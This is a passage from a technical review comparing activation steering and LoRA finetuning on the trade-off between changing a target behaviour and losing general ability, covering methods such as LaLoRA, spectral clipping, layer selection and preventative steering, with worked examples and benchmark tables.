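Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured the effect of strength on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each prompt they took two sensible answers, one showing the target behaviour and one showing its opposite. The ratio of their probabilities measures the behaviour. Their combined probability measures whether the model still gives sensible answers at all, because a model that drifts into nonsense gives less probability to both. (They call this "utility", but it isn't the benchmark average that other steering papers mean by the word.)

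The combined probability peaks near λ = 0 and falls on both sides. On a log-odds scale, they fit it with β × D(λ) + b, where β and b are constants and

D(λ) = [1 + (λ − λ₀)²/L]^(−p)

D is 1 at the peak, λ₀. L sets how far λ can move before the losses become serious, and p sets how steeply they grow. The formula for the behaviour multiplies a similar D by a term that grows in proportion to λ. For a simple illustration, set λ₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, use the same D for both, and ignore the other constants:

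| Strength λ | Sensible answers: D | Behavioural gain: λ × D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Steering at λ = 4 produces the same behavioural gain as at λ = 1 but reduces general ability far more. A researcher who looks only at behaviour would choose λ = 2, although λ = 1 gives four fifths of that gain with less than half the loss in general ability.

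Xu, Wu and colleagues suggest that strong steering pushes activations out of the region that the rest of the network learned to process. The formula's fits are close, with R² typically above 0.97 for the sensible-answer curve, but they are weak evidence for this explanation because the formula has several free constants, with separate ones for positive and negative λ. The researchers found curves of much the same shape when they multiplied a finished LoRA update BA by different amounts, but they didn't vary the length of LoRA training or the number of training examples.

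*Does Steering Break Your Model?* compared 23 methods, including prompting and LoRA, on two Gemma 2 models. It looked for a wider range of damage, using eleven measures such as MMLU, mathematics, fluency, social bias and wrongful refusals. Average damage generally rose as the target behaviour increased. Some weak settings improved MMLU on the smaller model, but the gains vanished or turned into losses when the direction was reversed, so they probably came from the particular concept. Any steering method that produced more of the target behaviour than a written prompt also did more damage.

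### Choosing the strength under a limit on losses

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, turned this trade-off into a rule for choosing λ. Raj tested contrastive activation addition on four instruction-tuned models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B), steering each model both up and down on the seven behaviours from the original study of the method, for a total of 56 combinations. The behavioural score is the probability the model gives to whichever of two answers shows the behaviour.

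The protocol has four steps:

1. Build a mean-difference vector in every layer from one set of examples. Within each layer, rescale the seven behaviours' vectors to the same length.
2. Choose the layer on behaviour alone, using separate validation examples. A first scan tries λ = 1 and λ = −1 in every layer. The nine layers around the best one then get a finer search, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and the winner is the layer with the largest total gain in the two directions.
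3. Keep that layer and measure MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag at each strength. For each benchmark, compute a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. A strength qualifies only if the lower end of all three intervals is within the limit, which is a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Of the strengths that qualify, take the one with the largest behavioural gain, or zero if no other strength qualifies and helps.
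4. Freeze the layer and strength, then test them on new behavioural examples and new benchmark questions. A setting that fails is not replaced.

For hallucination in Llama 3.1, Raj averaged the differences between the fabricated and factual answers in 900 pairs and used another 300 pairs for validation. The search selected layer 13 of 32. The candidate strengths for reducing hallucination were λ = −0.5, −1, −1.5 and −2, plus no steering. Raj tested each candidate on 1,500 MMLU questions, 1,418 from ARC-Challenge and 1,500 from HellaSwag, and rejected any that did badly on even one benchmark.

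Raj later tested the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on 150 TruthfulQA questions and found real but modest effects. Steering against hallucination shifted the probability by 4.2 percentage points in the intended direction (95% interval 2.2 to 6.2), and steering towards it shifted it by 3.7 points the other way.

### How many settings passed

Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings, the average behavioural gain was 12.5 percentage points on the validation examples and 12.4 on new ones. Random vectors of the same length, and vectors built from the same pairs with shuffled labels, had almost no effect on the behaviour. So the gains came from the learned direction rather than from disturbing the model in general.

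The limits on lost ability were harder to meet:

| Limit on loss | Nonzero settings chosen | Passed both held-out tests | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16.1% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 76.8% |

Under the 1-point limit, the rule left the model unsteered in 32 of the 56 combinations. Of the 24 settings it chose, 23 passed the behavioural test but only 9 passed the benchmark test. None of Llama 2's three settings passed both tests, compared with four of Mistral's five.

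A steering setting can fail the benchmark test even if the model didn't lose more than a point. Suppose steering changes 90 of 1,500 answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy is unchanged, but the 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to +1.2 points, so the setting fails. Raj acknowledges that the strictest limit is sensitive to this uncertainty. Choosing settings because they passed once also favours those that got lucky, so the chosen settings will tend to do somewhat worse on new questions.

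The results may slightly understate what steering can do, because Raj chose the layer without considering general ability. Steering at another layer might have improved behaviour nearly as much with less loss of general ability.

### Damage outside the protected benchmarks

Raj also tested the 3-point settings on two benchmarks that were not used to choose them. GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.24 percentage points on average, more than three times the limit on the protected benchmarks. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of encyclopedia articles, rose by 6.63%.

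The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear drop individually. But there is good reason to expect larger losses on GSM8K than on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, because the model writes out a solution with the vector added at every token, and one early mistake can spoil the rest. Attention rerouting, which makes a model lose track of details in the problem, could also contribute.

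Stronger steering did more damage on both tests. To compare strengths across layers and models, Raj divided the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activations it was added to. This relative strength had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the increase in WikiText-2 loss and 0.57 with the drop in GSM8K score.

The 10-point drop is still much smaller than the one Luo and colleagues found with the same steering method. When they chose λ for truthfulness alone, Llama 3.1's GSM8K score fell from 75 to 14. The experiments differ in other ways, and Raj's figure is an average over four models and seven behaviours, but Raj also limited the drop on three other benchmarks, which probably prevented much of the damage.

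The behavioural effects also carried over unevenly to free text. Raj gave the models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 4 without knowing which were steered:

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

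Sycophancy was the only behavior that steering changed as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination had worked on TruthfulQA's two-option questions in three of the four models, but it made the written answers slightly worse.

These scores also leave out the worst failures, because Raj first removed the prompts for which some of Llama 3.1's answers were still running after 4,096 tokens. These were 7 of the 24 prompts when steering the model away from refusing and 5 of 24 when steering it towards hallucination. All of these settings had met the 3-point limit when Raj chose them.

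### A commercial tool at its default strength

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested steering as an ordinary customer might use it. They used Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that takes a written request such as "be funny" and picks matching directions from a sparse autoencoder. They applied 14 such requests to Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and had the models reason step by step through 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. GPT-4o-mini rated, on five-point scales, how well the answers showed the requested behaviour and how coherent they were.

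| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B, request in the prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

Steering lowered accuracy by about 18 points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger, compared with the same models unsteered. The paper's main figures, drops of 20 and 13.5 points, are relative to prompting. The size of the drop depended heavily on the style requested. On the 8B model, accuracy was 60.8% when steering towards concise answers but 24.7% when steering towards educational ones, which is about chance level for four-option questions.

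Some of this loss comes from answers that didn't finish properly and were marked wrong because they lacked the required tag. Sprejer and colleagues note that the answers without tags were mostly incoherent, so the missing tags weren't just formatting errors.

They tested each model only at the default strength, which gives one point on the curve for each. A lower setting might have kept much of the behavioural effect with far less damage, as the limits in Raj's experiment did. The larger model might also have lost less only because the default is milder for it.

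### Steering only where it is needed

A fixed vector affects every token, including those where the target behaviour is irrelevant. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, reduce this waste with DSAS, which multiplies the strength by a number between 0 and 1 for each token. Applied to contrastive activation addition, it gives

h' = h + g(h)λv, where g(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ·h + c)))

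The gate g is a small classifier in each layer. When the goal is to stop a model from writing toxic text, the gate learns to tell 32 toxic sentences from 32 harmless ones using each sentence's average activation. At inference, g is close to 1 for tokens that resemble the toxic sentences and close to 0 for the rest. A separate set of 32 harmless sentences helps define v.

They varied λ from 0 to 10 and chose the least toxic setting that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowered MMLU by at most 3% of its original value:

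| Model | Toxicity: original | Fixed vector | With DSAS | MMLU: original | Fixed vector | With DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 60.8% | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 53.1% | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

DSAS left less toxicity on all three models, with nearly the same loss on MMLU. CAST, a simpler on-off rule, did almost as well on Qwen2.5-7B, with 11.1% toxicity and no loss on MMLU, but did much worse on Gemma. The LessWrong post *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports a similar result for honesty. Steering only the tokens on the misaligned side of a classifier's boundary reduced ability by a fraction of the amount that uniform steering did.

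The retention tests suit DSAS because encyclopedia text and exam questions contain little toxicity, so the gate should stay mostly closed. DSAS would help less with a behaviour that should apply to every answer, such as a particular tone. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also chose λ using the scores they report, without a held-out test like Raj's.

### What a fair comparison with LoRA would require

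LoRA and steering need to produce the same behavioural gain before their effects on general ability can be compared fairly. In Luo and colleagues' main results, plain query steering reduced general ability more than LoRA did, but it also changed the target behaviour much more. Angular steering allows a closer comparison. On Llama, it scored only 1.5 points higher than LoRA on TruthfulQA and kept 15.5 more points of utility. This result favours steering, but the LoRA adapter may have been poorly tuned.

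Researchers could compare the methods at equal gains by testing many settings of each and finding the most general ability each retains at every level of the target behaviour, as Liu and colleagues did for LoRA and full finetuning.

A fair comparison requires a similar search for good settings for both methods. The search should cover strength and layer for steering, and learning rate and training length for LoRA. For LoRA, it should preferably also cover the factor that scales the weight update BA after training.

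*Does Steering Break Your Model?* tried 14 strengths for most of its steering methods but only one learning rate per model for LoRA. It trained LoRA for 24 epochs on 72 examples and did no scaling afterwards. Even so, on the smaller Gemma model, LoRA raised the score for the target concept by 1.08 out of 2, while lowering relevance to the instruction by 0.30 and fluency by 0.03. The mean-difference vector raised the concept score by only 0.31 and lowered relevance and fluency by about 0.26 each. More tuning would probably have widened LoRA's lead. However, these scores measure the quality of the steered answers, not retention on unrelated tasks.

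How researchers obtain the vector matters too. When Xu, Wu and colleagues trained a steering vector and a LoRA adapter with the same objective, the two scored 1.65 and 1.64 out of 2 on ten AxBench concepts on both models. The mean-difference vector scored only 1.06 on Gemma and 1.00 on Qwen. Comparing LoRA with a mean-difference vector therefore combines the effect of changing weights instead of activations with the effect of gradient training.

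A comparison should score both methods on the same benchmarks, and neither method should be tuned on them. Raj's GSM8K results show why some of these benchmarks should also differ in kind from the ones used for tuning, and at least one should require long written answers. If steering uses general examples for calibration, as SKOP does, LoRA should be allowed to train on the same examples as replay.

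Researchers would have to repeat all of this at several training set sizes to find out how the comparison changes with more data. Retuning both methods at each size would show the best results a developer can achieve, while keeping the settings fixed would isolate the effect of the data. One series of LoRA runs should also keep the number of update steps constant by making fewer passes over the larger training sets. Researchers would need to repeat each LoRA run with several random seeds and compute each steering vector from several random samples of the examples, because either method can look better or worse by chance.

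## Reducing the loss by constraining what LoRA changes

A LoRA update changes a model in many directions at once, and some of those changes harm general ability more than others. Several methods are designed to limit the harmful changes during training, and most need little or no general data. Their main experiments don't vary the number of distinct training examples, so they can't show whether a constraint would slow the decline that Luo and colleagues found as that number grew. Some experiments do measure how forgetting changes as training gets longer.

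### LaLoRA: protecting sensitive parameters

LaLoRA, the method proposed in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation*, estimates which adapter parameters the model's existing abilities are most sensitive to, then penalises changes to them. It adapts elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a 2017 method for training networks on one task after another. The steps are:

1. Attach a new LoRA adapter, with B at zero as usual.
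2. Run the model on a few general questions. For each adapter parameter, compute the gradient of the log-probability of the right answer, which measures how much a small change to that parameter would alter the prediction.
3. Square the gradients and add them up over the batches of questions. The result is the parameter's sensitivity, pᵢ.
4. Finetune on the target task with a penalty added to the loss:

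loss = task loss + (w/2) × Σ pᵢ(θᵢ − μᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a parameter, μᵢ is its starting value, and w sets the weight of the penalty. (The paper writes λ for w.)

The name comes from the Laplace approximation in statistics, which uses a bell curve centred on the starting values to describe how plausible different parameter values are, given the general data. The more sensitive a parameter is, the narrower its curve. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the curve, apart from a constant and the weight w.

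Suppose an adapter has two parameters, both starting at 0, with sensitivities p₁ = 4 and p₂ = 0.01. The task loss is ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)², so training on the target task alone would move both to 1. With a penalty of weight w, each parameter ends at 1/(1 + wpᵢ). The last column gives the estimated added loss on general text, ½Σpᵢθᵢ².

| Penalty weight w | θ₁ (sensitive) | θ₂ (insensitive) | Task loss | Added general loss |
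|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.005 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.001 |

At w = 1, the model fits the task less well but avoids nearly all of the general loss. A penalty that ignored sensitivity would have to hold both parameters at about 0.21 to keep the general loss as low, and the task loss would then be 0.63 instead of 0.32.

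### What LaLoRA gained

The main experiment finetuned Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K for 15 epochs, with rank-16 adapters on the query and key matrices. The sensitivities came from a single batch of four examples from each of WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, and the retention score is the average on the same three benchmarks. These are averages over three random seeds:

| Penalty weight w | Retention | GSM8K |
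|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain LoRA) | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| 1 | 62.7% | 26.2% |
| 10 | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| 100 | 64.0% | 24.6% |
| 1,000 | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| 10,000 | 65.2% | 25.8% |
| 100,000 | 65.7% | 24.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 65.9% | 22.3% |

The researchers used validation data to choose w = 1,000 as the setting that favours retention. It retained 4.0 points more than plain LoRA but scored 0.8 points lower on GSM8K. Retention rises with w throughout the table, while GSM8K scores show no clear trend until the last row. Most of the GSM8K differences are no larger than the variation between seeds.

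The gain was bigger on Llama-3.1-8B, where w = 5,000 raised retention from plain LoRA's 61.6% to 70.6% and GSM8K accuracy from 34.9% to 40.9%. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on the harder MATH problems instead, w = 100 raised retention from 58.8% to 63.2% and accuracy from 7.8% to 9.9%.

On Llama-3.1-8B, plain LoRA kept losing retention after its GSM8K accuracy peaked at epoch 7. It had lost about 5.4 points by then, and by the end of training its retention was 9 points below that of the LaLoRA model. These epochs repeat the same problems, so the result is evidence about longer training, not about more examples. LaLoRA also improved the trade-off between learning and forgetting in separate runs of several lengths.

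Plain LoRA may be a weak baseline here. The team picked its learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁴, for accuracy on the target task, and a lower rate might have improved retention without any penalty. The GSM8K scores are also low for these models, perhaps because answers were limited to 128 tokens, which would cut off longer solutions.

Fitting the penalty and measuring retention on the same benchmarks also makes LaLoRA look more effective than it is. Fitting the penalty on only WinoGrande or only ARC-Challenge still reduced forgetting on all three benchmarks, so the benefit extends beyond the one that supplied the examples. But all three are multiple-choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether LaLoRA preserves the model's ability to write long answers.

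### The penalty acts only on B

LaLoRA's penalty does not restrain A, one of the adapter's two matrices. Because the other matrix, B, starts at zero, a small change to A leaves the product BA at zero and has no effect on the model. The gradient and sensitivity of every entry of A are therefore zero.

The paper's measurements fit this. The paper divides the parameters into three groups by sensitivity, and the least sensitive group has 2,752,512 parameters with a sensitivity of exactly zero. That is the number of entries in A across the adapted matrices of Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers × 2 matrices × 16 × 3,072). The zeros result from how LoRA is initialized, although the paper presents this group as parameters that are free to learn the new task because the old abilities don't need them.

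Under LaLoRA, the most sensitive entries of B changed about 110 times less than under plain LoRA, and the rest about 22 times less. LaLoRA's whole update BA is therefore probably much smaller than plain LoRA's, and some of the retention may come from its smaller size alone.

A simpler penalty that gives every parameter the same sensitivity partly tests this. On GSM8K with the 3B model, it reached 18.4% accuracy at 65.7% retention, while LaLoRA reached 24.9% at the same retention. On MATH, however, the simpler penalty did as well as LaLoRA at high retention (7.6% accuracy at 65.7% retention, against 6.6% at 65.9%). The simpler penalty also restrains A, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the sensitivities. A uniform penalty on B alone would be a better test.

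LaLoRA adds little time to training. Estimating the sensitivities took less than a second per benchmark, and the penalty added 0.006 seconds to a training step of about 0.8 seconds. Versions that also track how parameters interact did no better. Most of the extra work is in the search for w, which covered six orders of magnitude and requires validation scores on both the target task and general tests.

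### Choosing which layers to adapt

Another option is to leave some layers without an adapter. In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) choose which layers to adapt by running the original model on 100 prompts from the target task. For each layer, they compute the cosine similarity between the vectors that enter and leave it at the last token of the prompt. They put LoRA adapters only in layers where the average similarity is below 0.85, the layers that change the vector's direction most.

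The reasoning is that these layers matter most to the target task. Pang and colleagues computed each layer's sensitivity by squaring gradients, much as LaLoRA does, but they used answers from the target task and took gradients for the model's own weights. Across four models and two tasks, layers with lower similarity tended to have higher sensitivity, with rank correlations between −0.76 and −0.91. The similarities take much less computation because they need no gradients and no written answers.

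This explains why the chosen layers should learn well, but not why changing them should do less harm elsewhere. A layer could easily be sensitive on both the target task and general text, and LaLoRA would then limit changes to the same layer that this method selects for training.

The results are good all the same. After three epochs on about 10,000 mathematics problems at rank 128, the models had these average scores:

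| Model | Maths: original | Maths: LoRA | Maths: selected layers | General: original | General: LoRA | General: random layers | General: selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.0 | 65.8 | 66.9 | 59.1 | 43.8 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.3 | 64.0 | 64.8 | 32.0 | 25.4 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.1 | 55.4 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 46.2 |

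The general score averages ARC-Challenge and two tests of common sense, OpenBookQA and Social IQA. Selecting layers raised this score by 6 to 14 points over ordinary LoRA and also slightly improved mathematics. After training on code, it raised the general score by only 1.2 to 6.2 points.

The "random layers" column shows how much of the benefit comes from adapting fewer layers, regardless of which ones. On Llama-3.2-3B, which had the largest gain, a random choice of the same number of layers provided 12.9 of the 14.3 points. On the other three models, it provided well under half. Adapting fewer layers also means training fewer parameters at the same rank, and Pang and colleagues don't compare their method with all-layer LoRA at a lower rank.

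Part of the general score probably reflects whether the model answers in a usable format, as in PEFT-Arena. After mathematics training with ordinary LoRA, Llama-3-8B scored 18.5% on Social IQA, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. The original model's ARC-Challenge score rose from 33.1% to 68.9% after LoRA training on code, which is unlikely to have taught it that much science.

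Pang and colleagues also tried a LoRA version of EWC, which is closely related to LaLoRA. It raised the general score after mathematics training by 2 to 7 points, but layer selection raised it more on every model. Layer selection also helped DoRA and PiSSA. Even without it, PiSSA retained 59.0% on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 43.8% for LoRA. This goes against the studies in which PiSSA forgot the most.

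The method needs no general data. Its only new setting is the threshold, which stayed at 0.85 throughout, and scoring the layers of Llama-3.2-3B took 2.8 seconds. Training was 10% to 30% faster because the method uses fewer adapters. But Pang and colleagues tested only one dataset size and one training length per task, so it isn't clear whether the chosen layers would still be a good choice with longer training.

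### Capping the strength of the update

LaLoRA and layer selection control where LoRA changes the model. Spectral methods instead control the singular values of the update BA.

Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, put a cap on these values. They write the adapter as a sum of r pieces, each with its own trained strength sₙ, and an extra penalty keeps the pieces at right angles to one another so that the strengths really are singular values. During training they clip each strength:

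sₙ ← min(max(sₙ, 0), σ_max)

The cap σ_max is a chosen quantile of the original weight matrix's singular values, so it adjusts to each matrix's scale.

A cap should help with long training because it limits how large the largest singular value of BA can grow, however long training continues. In Xie and Alanwar's formula, an intruder dimension appears once that value passes a certain point.

Wi and Park measured retention by how well the finetuned models still predicted ordinary text:

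| Model and new task | General measure | Original | LoRA | Clipped | Largest singular value: LoRA | Largest singular value: clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, paraphrases | Accuracy on missing words | 61.6% | 3.8% | 32.0% | 3.39 | 0.94 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | Accuracy on missing words | 61.6% | 32.4% | 51.3% | 12.12 | 0.45 |
| LLaMA-7B, common sense | Perplexity on books | 6.66 | 8.69 | 7.79 | 13.16 | 5.09 |
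| LLaMA-2-7B, common sense | Perplexity on books | 6.61 | 11.36 | 8.29 | 21.46 | 8.70 |

Clipping reduced forgetting in all four rows and raised accuracy on the new task, by about one point for RoBERTa and by 3 to 5 points for the larger models. On LLaMA-2-7B, it prevented about two thirds of the increase in perplexity.

In the table, though, stronger updates don't always cause more forgetting. LoRA's update for film reviews was more than three times as strong as its update for paraphrases, yet RoBERTa forgot much less. The direction of an update must also matter, and a cap on strength doesn't constrain it.

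Clipping may not be responsible for all of the improvement. For film reviews, writing the adapter as separate pieces with trained strengths, without a cap, raised accuracy on missing words from 32.4% to 49.7%, and the full method added only 1.6 points. For paraphrases, the same change raised the score from 3.8% to 17.6%, and the full method raised it further to 32.0%.

Wi and Park also give a proof that larger singular values cause forgetting, using the same Laplace approximation as LaLoRA. Their bound multiplies the size of the update by the smallest sensitivity in any direction. A large network almost certainly has some direction that general predictions barely depend on, so the smallest sensitivity is close to zero and the bound is very weak.

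The method uses no general data. A developer has to choose the quantile, but Wi and Park found stable results over a wide range and serious forgetting only when the cap was very loose. They tracked RoBERTa's forgetting across the epochs of a training run, but they didn't vary the training set size in their main experiments.

### Spreading the update over more directions

Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, encourage the adapter to use its directions evenly. They found that adapters with a high rank use their available directions very unevenly. They measured this with an "effective rank" based on Shannon entropy, but for training they use a version that is easier to compute, based on Rényi-2 entropy:

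effective rank = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

If four singular values are equal, the effective rank is 4. If they are 3, 1, 1 and 1, it is 12²/84, or about 1.7. Training then minimises

loss = task loss − w × log(effective rank)

so the model gets a small reward for spreading the update out. The formula can be computed directly from A and B without a singular value decomposition.

Unlike clipping, this penalty doesn't limit the size of the update, because multiplying all the singular values by ten leaves the effective rank unchanged. But for an update of a given overall size, spreading it more evenly across directions weakens the strongest one. In the example, four equal values with the same sum of squares would each be 1.7, compared with the original maximum of 3. Both methods may therefore work partly by limiting the strongest direction.

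In the main test, Sawada and Goyal finetuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on a million tokens of school mathematics, instructions in Hausa and Czech–English translation. They adapted one MLP matrix per layer at rank 896, the highest possible for that matrix. Lower perplexity is better in both columns:

| Penalty weight w | Perplexity on training mixture | Perplexity on encyclopedia text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain LoRA) | 4.77 | 19.6 |
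| 0.01 | 4.38 | 15.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.53 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 4.69 | about 14.1 |

Three very small adapters that barely learned the mixture ended at 13.0 to 13.2 on the encyclopedia text, which is probably close to the original model's value. If so, the penalty prevents roughly two thirds or more of the forgetting, with no loss of learning.

The penalty helped much less at lower ranks than at rank 896, which few people use. With w = 0.01, it lowered encyclopedia perplexity by 1.04 at rank 512, 0.34 at rank 128, and hardly at all at rank 4. Plain LoRA at rank 4 already had a perplexity of only 13.6, although it learned less. The penalty therefore seems most useful when learning a varied dataset requires a high rank.

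The reason the penalty works is also uncertain. Sawada and Goyal tested an adapter that limits the size of the update instead, and it performed about as well as the penalty at w = 0.01. They acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effect of an even update from that of a bounded one. The penalty didn't reduce the share of the model's singular-value strength in directions unlike the original ones (0.97 with it and 0.96 without), so it apparently doesn't work by removing intruder dimensions.

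The timing of the penalty also matters. In a run of about 500 steps on Hausa instructions, applying it from the first step lowered encyclopedia perplexity from 21.8 to 18.9 but raised perplexity on the training data from 22.6 to 24.7. Starting it at step 400 lowered encyclopedia perplexity to 19.8 without impairing learning. Applying the penalty only in the last fifth of training therefore achieved about 70% of the reduction. This suggests that a developer can repair much of the damage late, as Huang and colleagues did by scaling down finished updates.

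The method doesn't need general data for training, but a developer still needs some to check retention. The developer also has to choose w and the starting step. The main experiments held the token budget fixed, so they don't show whether the penalty becomes more useful as the data grows.

### Starting from the middle of the spectrum

PiSSA initializes its adapter from the components of a weight matrix with the largest singular values, and MiLoRA from those with the smallest. *Least but not Last* (Quercia, Bangun and colleagues, 2026) tested components in between and found that starting from the middle ones often caused the least forgetting.

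The clearest evidence comes from image classification. A model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was finetuned on 11 smaller datasets for up to 200 epochs at rank 32. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, accuracy was between 91.5% and 91.8% for every adapter starting point. But ImageNet accuracy fell by 15.6 points with plain LoRA, 7.2 with PiSSA, 5.8 with MiLoRA, and 3.4 to 4.0 with three intermediate starting points.

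Forgetting therefore follows a U-shaped curve across starting points, lowest in the middle, and the gap between the middle and the ends widened as training went on. This is one of the few direct tests of how a constraint performs over longer training.

MiLoRA's result is the surprising one, because the weakest pieces should matter least to the old task. Quercia and colleagues confirmed that deleting a weak piece from the original model does little harm. But during training, A and B rotate into directions outside the pieces they started from. Starting from the strongest or weakest pieces disturbed the strongest piece more than starting from the middle did. That fits Li and colleagues' finding that changes to the dominant directions cause much of the forgetting.

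The language results are less clear. Quercia and colleagues finetuned LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics, measuring forgetting with the same kind of cross-entropy as Kalajdzievski:

| Starting point | Learning-rate setting | Mathematics | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest (PiSSA) | PiSSA's own | 39.5% | 3.26 |
| Strongest (PiSSA) | High | 21.3% | 7.23 |
| A quarter of the way down | High | 42.8% | 3.84 |
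| Halfway | High | 42.5% | 3.64 |
| Three quarters of the way down | High | 43.0% | 3.61 |
| Weakest (MiLoRA) | High | 32.0% | 5.00 |
| Weakest (MiLoRA) | MiLoRA's own | 40.2% | 4.27 |

At the high learning rate, some runs that started from either end became unstable, which explains much of their poor average. The intermediate adapters remained stable and learned the most. But PiSSA at its own, lower learning rate forgot less than any of them, so the intermediate adapters' advantage is mainly that they stay stable at a rate where the model learns more.

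This method needs no general data, only a singular value decomposition of each matrix before training. In the image experiments, any starting point from about 16% to 66% of the way down the list of singular values worked well, so the choice doesn't need to be precise. The learning rate still needs tuning.

### Preventative steering

Activation steering can also control what LoRA learns. Anthropic's research on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as evil, introduced preventative steering. This technique adds the trait's vector to the model's activations during finetuning and removes it once training ends.

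Adding the vector for an unwanted trait during finetuning can keep the weights from learning that trait. Suppose that fitting some bad training data requires the activations to shift by 3 units along the evil vector v. Ordinary finetuning changes the weights until they produce that shift. If steering already adds 3v, the weights don't need to change to produce it, and removing the vector after training removes the shift. If steering adds only v, the weights still have to change to produce the other 2 units.

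The obvious worry is that training under such a strong push would damage other abilities, particularly when the data is harmless. In this case there is no evil shift to supply, so the weights may instead have to learn to cancel the vector. The researchers tested this in a preliminary follow-up by finetuning on correct answers to medical questions while adding the evil vector at a strength of 3:

| Model | MMLU |
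|---|---|
| Original | 72.4 |
| Finetuned | 68.8 |
| Finetuned with preventative steering | 72.3 |

Steering prevented nearly all of the 3.6-point loss without blocking learning. The rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% with or without it. It is unclear why an evil vector should protect general knowledge during training on good medical advice. Repeating the test with a random vector of the same length would show whether the direction matters, and using several seeds would show whether the gain is reliable.

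A reader of Anthropic's announcement questioned its statement that preventative steering caused little or no loss of ability. By that reader's approximate figures, steering at a strength of 1 reduced evil behaviour from about 90% to 50% in one experiment, but also lowered MMLU from about 58% to 50%. If that reading is right, steering substantially reduced the model's ability in that experiment, beyond any loss from the finetuning itself. The medical result doesn't rule this out, because training on correct medical answers does far less to change the model's character than training on data that makes it evil 90% of the time.

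These figures come from single datasets, so they don't show whether the protection lasts with longer training or more data. With a fixed vector it might not, because if more training kept strengthening the trait, the required shift could exceed what the vector supplies, and the weights would start to learn the rest. Preventative steering uses no general data, but the developer has to know in advance which trait to guard against, build a vector for it and choose a strength.

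## Reducing the loss by changing the training data

Developers can also change the training data to reduce the loss of general capabilities. They can add general text (replay), cover more kinds of task or have the model write its own training answers. Replay has the most direct evidence on how forgetting grows with the size of the training set, although that evidence comes from full finetuning rather than LoRA.

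### A little pretraining text goes a long way

For *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune and colleagues finetuned GPT-2-style models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion parameters. Each finetuning set held between 300,000 and 30 million tokens from one of 12 domains, such as emails, scientific papers or code. Pretraining text made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of what the model saw. Across 1,500 runs, they fitted this law:

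L = L₀ + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

L is the model's loss on pretraining text after finetuning and L₀ is its loss before, so the rest of the formula is the increase in loss due to forgetting. D is the number of distinct finetuning tokens, N is the number of model parameters, and p is the share of pretraining text. A, B, E, α and β are positive constants that differ between domains.

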